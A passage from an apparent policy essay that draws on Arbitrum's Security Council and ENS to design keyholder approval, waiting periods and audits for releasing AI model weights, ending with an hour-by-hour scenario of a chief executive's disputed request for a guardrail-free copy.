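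Alternatively, employees could check procedure and outsiders could judge legitimacy, each group with its own key. The employees' key would open the weights only inside the company's systems, and giving anyone else a copy would require both keys. The outsiders would then see few requests, all of them unusual. However, employees who answer to the requester might classify a bad request as routine, and the outsiders would never learn of it. The outsiders should therefore receive a full list of routine grants each month and be able to reopen any of them. Employees should also be able to refer a request to the outsiders without asking a manager.

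Separate groups seem better for a company with a thousand requests a year, because the people who judge legitimacy then don't spend most of their time approving requests. A company with thirty requests could reasonably give both duties to the same five people.

### Arbitrum's Security Council

The closest working precedent for a combined arrangement is Arbitrum's Security Council, whose members have both duties. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, and holders of its token, ARB, vote on its rules. The council's twelve elected members can change the network's software. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* requires nine of them to approve an action, so four can block it.

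In a "true security emergency", nine members can make any change immediately, but the council must later publish a report explaining what it did and why. For routine upgrades and maintenance, the council can skip the token holders' vote, but the change takes effect only after about 18 days. Routine actions once needed only seven approvals. OpenZeppelin reviewed the code for raising that number to nine in its *AIP Security Council Improvement Proposal*. Both powers now require nine approvals and differ in how soon changes take effect.

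The council has used its emergency power in several notable cases.

| Date | What the council did | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| **September 2024** | Upgraded the software to fix two flaws that could have halted the network. | Seven days after the warning. |
| **October 2025** | Changed one setting to prevent a bug from making the network's computers disagree. | Just over two hours after the warning. |
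| **April 2026** | Froze 30,766 ether stolen from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency project. | Within days of the theft. |
| **May 2026** | Blocked a command that could have stopped token holders from carrying out upgrades. | About 66 hours after the warning. |
| **October 2026** | Froze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB stolen from the exchange Binance. | Release needs a token holders' vote and a further wait. |

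In the first two cases, the members mainly had to decide whether a repair was sound. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024) says they received the code and an outside audit before they began signing. For the 2025 change, which was much simpler, they checked it themselves without an audit. According to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025), 11 of the 12 members were available to join a call 22 minutes after the first warning.

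In April 2026 members of Arbitrum's Security Council had to decide whether to take stolen ether from the thief who controlled it. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) puts the whole theft at $292 million. According to the council's report, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council briefly changed a contract on Ethereum so that it could send a transaction in the thief's name, moved the ether to a frozen address, and changed the contract back. Griff Green, a member, wrote of "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political" (quoted in index.vn, 2026). The report describes the technical work in detail but not the ethical debate. People who replied to it mostly welcomed the freeze, but one wrote that "the absence of a framework around it is the problem," and several asked for published rules on when the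 council may do this and who may request it.

The council also decides what counts as an emergency. The May report, also titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), states that no funds were ever at risk and that an attacker's command would have waited seven days in a queue, where the council could have cancelled it. The council had a good reason not to use its routine power, which has an 18-day wait, because that is longer than the seven-day queue and publishing the fix might have shown attackers the flaw. But a less scrupulous council could declare an emergency just to avoid the wait.

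Token holders' proposals can be mislabelled too. The proposer must mark each one as constitutional or non-constitutional. A non-constitutional proposal needs a smaller turnout and takes at least 27 days instead of 42. If the label is wrong, the constitution's only specific advice is that members should vote against the proposal.

### The dispute over judgment

Arbitrum's guidance for voters, *Security Council Members*, describes a judging role. A good member decides whether a proposed action will work and whether it is a good idea, which takes "both technical and non-technical judgement". The guidance describes a bad member as one who does the bare minimum and copies the others.

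OpenZeppelin, a security firm that held a seat on the council, went further in its March 2025 *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*. It wanted the constitution to let members act against a "governance attack", in which someone uses a proposal in bad faith to drain the organisation's money or reputation for the benefit of a few people. Such a proposal might win its vote fairly. OpenZeppelin conceded that people may disagree about whether a vote is legitimate or a hostile takeover, and that the decision will always be subjective. It wanted members who stay out of everyday politics and can decode a transaction without help, a skill candidates would demonstrate before the election.

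The Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the council, replied in a 2025 forum post, *Discussion*. It agreed with much of OpenZeppelin's description of a good member but declined to make technical tests compulsory, because fewer people were standing for election and tests might deter more candidates. It said it was equally important for members to be easy to reach and "ready to sign transactions when needed". It also rejected a suggestion that the council report on its past actions and individual members' performance, because this would be too much extra work.

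The Foundation has a point, since even a very capable member can't help during an attack if nobody can reach them. But its members also have a duty to judge, and voters have little way of telling whether they do. A company that wants its keyholders to judge legitimacy should accept the extra work.

ENS, another cryptocurrency organisation, provides readable names for Ethereum addresses and gives its council less discretion. It lists the situations in which the council should act, such as when a proposal breaks the ENS constitution or benefits only an attacker. According to ENS's document *Security Council*, the council can't propose or amend anything. Members must still use judgment, because one ground for acting is "malicious intent" and the council may also act in cases similar to those listed.

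### When the asset is a file

In most of Arbitrum's emergencies, the danger comes from doing nothing, so the council needs to act fast. It can usually correct a mistake, because frozen ether stays on the ledger and a vote can return it. With model weights, the urgent request is usually to release them, which can't be undone once someone has a copy. A company should imitate how Arbitrum freezes and releases money, but not the council's power to make any change immediately.

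Binance's case shows how slow a release can be. On 5 November it asked the token holders to return the assets frozen a week earlier, and estimated that the process would take about 49 days. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that Binance promised council members and others unlimited compensation for any legal claims, and said it would pause if a court order blocked the transfer. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the vote reached the required turnout on 2 December and was due to close two days later, followed by a wait of at least 18 days. A court also issued an injunction in November. An AI company's customers wouldn't accept a seven-week wait for every copy, but a few days for a guardrail-free model seems modest by comparison.

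Stopping a release can be much quicker. A guide co-written by Michael Lewellen describes a "pause guardian", a person or small group who can halt part of a system without waiting for the full council. Similarly, any one keyholder could pause a release for 24 hours but would need a second keyholder's agreement to extend the pause.

OpenZeppelin considered limiting Arbitrum's council to a veto but decided against it because a network under attack needs someone who can repair it. Keyholders guarding a file have nothing to repair, so a veto suits them better. OpenZeppelin also worried that attackers could submit so many proposals that a council with only a veto would miss a dangerous one. Flooding keyholders with requests won't work if silence counts as refusal, because unread requests are then refused. Keyholders who have been bribed could still block every request. ENS limits that danger by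 letting anyone remove its council's power after two years.

### Seven tools and what they cost

A waiting period helps against a requester who relies on haste. The company could wait 72 hours after the third approval before releasing a guardrail-free copy, and let any keyholder withdraw her approval in that time. New rules and new keyholders should also take effect only after a delay. At Arbitrum, even a member who replaces her own signing key must go through the 18-day delay. Waiting burdens people with real emergencies. Regular customers can avoid most of this burden by having a destination and a purpose reviewed months ahead, so the wait ends before they need the model.

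Arbitrum's delays let users who object withdraw their money before a change takes effect. The public can't escape the effects of a dangerous model, so waiting helps only if someone outside the requester's circle knows about the release and can stop it. Notifying the board's chair, an outside auditor and all five keyholders makes that possible, but it also creates more chances for a leak. In 2024, Arbitrum's council dealt with this risk by giving notice in stages. It first asked the people who run the network's computers to update their software, without mentioning security. The next day it said the update was a security fix but withheld the details. A company could likewise announce at once that someone has asked for a copy, and give the purpose only to people allowed to know it.

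Keyholders should have to give written reasons for approvals as well as refusals, naming whom they called and what they learned. This makes it harder for them to defer to a leader without admitting it. It might take each keyholder half an hour. A court can demand these written reasons, and some keyholders will respond by writing boilerplate.

Granting access with conditions and an end date stops a narrow permission from becoming a broad one. This works for access inside the company, where an administrator can close an account, but not for a copy of the weights on ordinary machines. The drawback is that honest researchers must reapply every month.

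Planted test requests show whether keyholders are checking. Arbitrum runs regular fire drills, but these mostly test whether members respond, not whether they would refuse a bad transaction. A company should plant bad requests that have persuasive paperwork. If it adds four of these to the 20 requests that get a full review each year, the extra reviews take 80 hours, at 20 hours each. The tests also make bad requests less rare for keyholders. If one of the 20 real requests is bad, they see five bad requests in 24 instead of one in 20. One risk is that somebody dismisses a real emergency as another test.

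Reviewing emergency approvals afterward discourages leaders from inventing emergencies. Someone who didn't approve the request should do the review within a week. At Arbitrum, by contrast, the council that acted also writes the report. A review can't recall weights that have already been copied, so emergency approvals should allow only things the company can undo, such as a logged session on its own machines.

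The last tool is a default for when keyholders disagree or can't be reached. If the request is for a copy of the weights, the default should be to keep them locked. Otherwise a requester could get a copy by waiting for a time when keyholders are away, such as a holiday weekend. The exception is when a court or another independent body has already found that someone is entitled to a copy. Named substitutes should then act in place of any keyholders who don't answer within a fixed time.

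### A year of 1,000 requests

Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests in a year and one of them is bad. The triggers send 20 to full review, where five keyholders each spend four hours on each request, or 400 hours in all. For each of the other 980, two employees each spend three minutes checking the procedure, or 98 hours in all. Giving every request a full review would take 20,000 hours.

If the bad request is among the 20, and each keyholder independently misses 30 percent of bad requests, the keyholders will stop it about 84 percent of the time. If it is among the 980 and its paperwork is in order, they won't stop it, and the company will have spent all 400 hours on honest requests.

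The chance of stopping the bad request is therefore the chance that a trigger catches it multiplied by 84 percent. If triggers work 90 percent of the time, the company has a 75 percent chance of stopping the request. If they work half the time, the chance is 42 percent. In the second case, perfect keyholders would raise the figure only to 50 percent, while perfect triggers would raise it to 84 percent. A company with mediocre triggers should improve them before it pays for longer reviews.

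Giving a random 20 of the 980 routine requests a full review would take another 400 hours and have only a 2 percent chance of including a single bad request. Random checks are better at exposing repeated sorting errors. If employees had wrongly sorted 50 requests as routine, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 65 percent of the time. The company can also test the triggers by planting mislabelled requests among the routine ones and counting how many reach full review. This takes little work because the person who planted a request can withdraw it as soon as it has been sorted.

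The company can also limit what a routine approval allows. If the software never lets anyone use a routine approval to move weights outside the company, switch off a monitor or open an unlogged session, a person who makes a bad request among the 980 gets only logged access on the company's own machines. That person might still misuse the model, but somebody could notice and end their access.

### The example request, hour by hour

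Suppose the company has adopted the separate groups and the tools above. A guardrail-free copy requires approval from three of the five outside keyholders, followed by a 72-hour wait. An emergency approval also takes three, but it can open only a logged session on the company's machines.

The chief executive's request arrives at 18:00. The software marks it for full review because it would send a copy of the model outside, the model has no guardrails, the requester is senior, the purpose is secret and the deadline is six hours away. The board's chair and an outside auditor immediately get notice that he has asked for a copy.

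By 18:20 two employees have phoned the chief executive and the head of security, who both confirm their signatures. The employees also find that someone added the cluster to the approved list at 17:30, which sets off two more triggers. They pass the file on because their own key can't release the copy.

By 19:30 three keyholders have approved a twelve-hour emergency session without the filters that block work on hostile code. They know little about the emergency yet, but they can end the session at any time. If the agency can send its code to the company, its analysts can start work now.

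At 20:00 a surrogate calls to report that two engineers have refused to remove the guardrails. Half an hour later, the chief executive's office says the agency's code is too secret to leave its network. This may be true, so the keyholders ask for the names of an official who can confirm it and the person who will read the cluster's logs.

At 21:00 the chief executive brings up the lawyer's contract with her. She knows that replacing her would gain him nothing tonight, because a successor couldn't vote for weeks. She writes down what he said, sends it to the other keyholders and stays. At 22:15 he declares an emergency, but that would only get him a session, and he already has one.

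At 23:30 the agency's duty officer will neither confirm nor deny anything. Two keyholders would approve the copy, but the other three refuse and list the questions that remain unanswered.

If the request was a pretext, the chief executive withdraws it at 23:40 and tries to open an unlogged session with the guardrail-free model. The permission he got in the spring lapsed after 30 days, and renewing it would have required a full review. He can use the twelve-hour session, but the auditor will read its logs in the morning.

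If the emergency is real and the code can't leave the agency, the delay is harmful. An official calls back with the missing answers at 09:00, and three keyholders have approved the copy by 13:00, but the agency receives it three days later, when the attack may be over.
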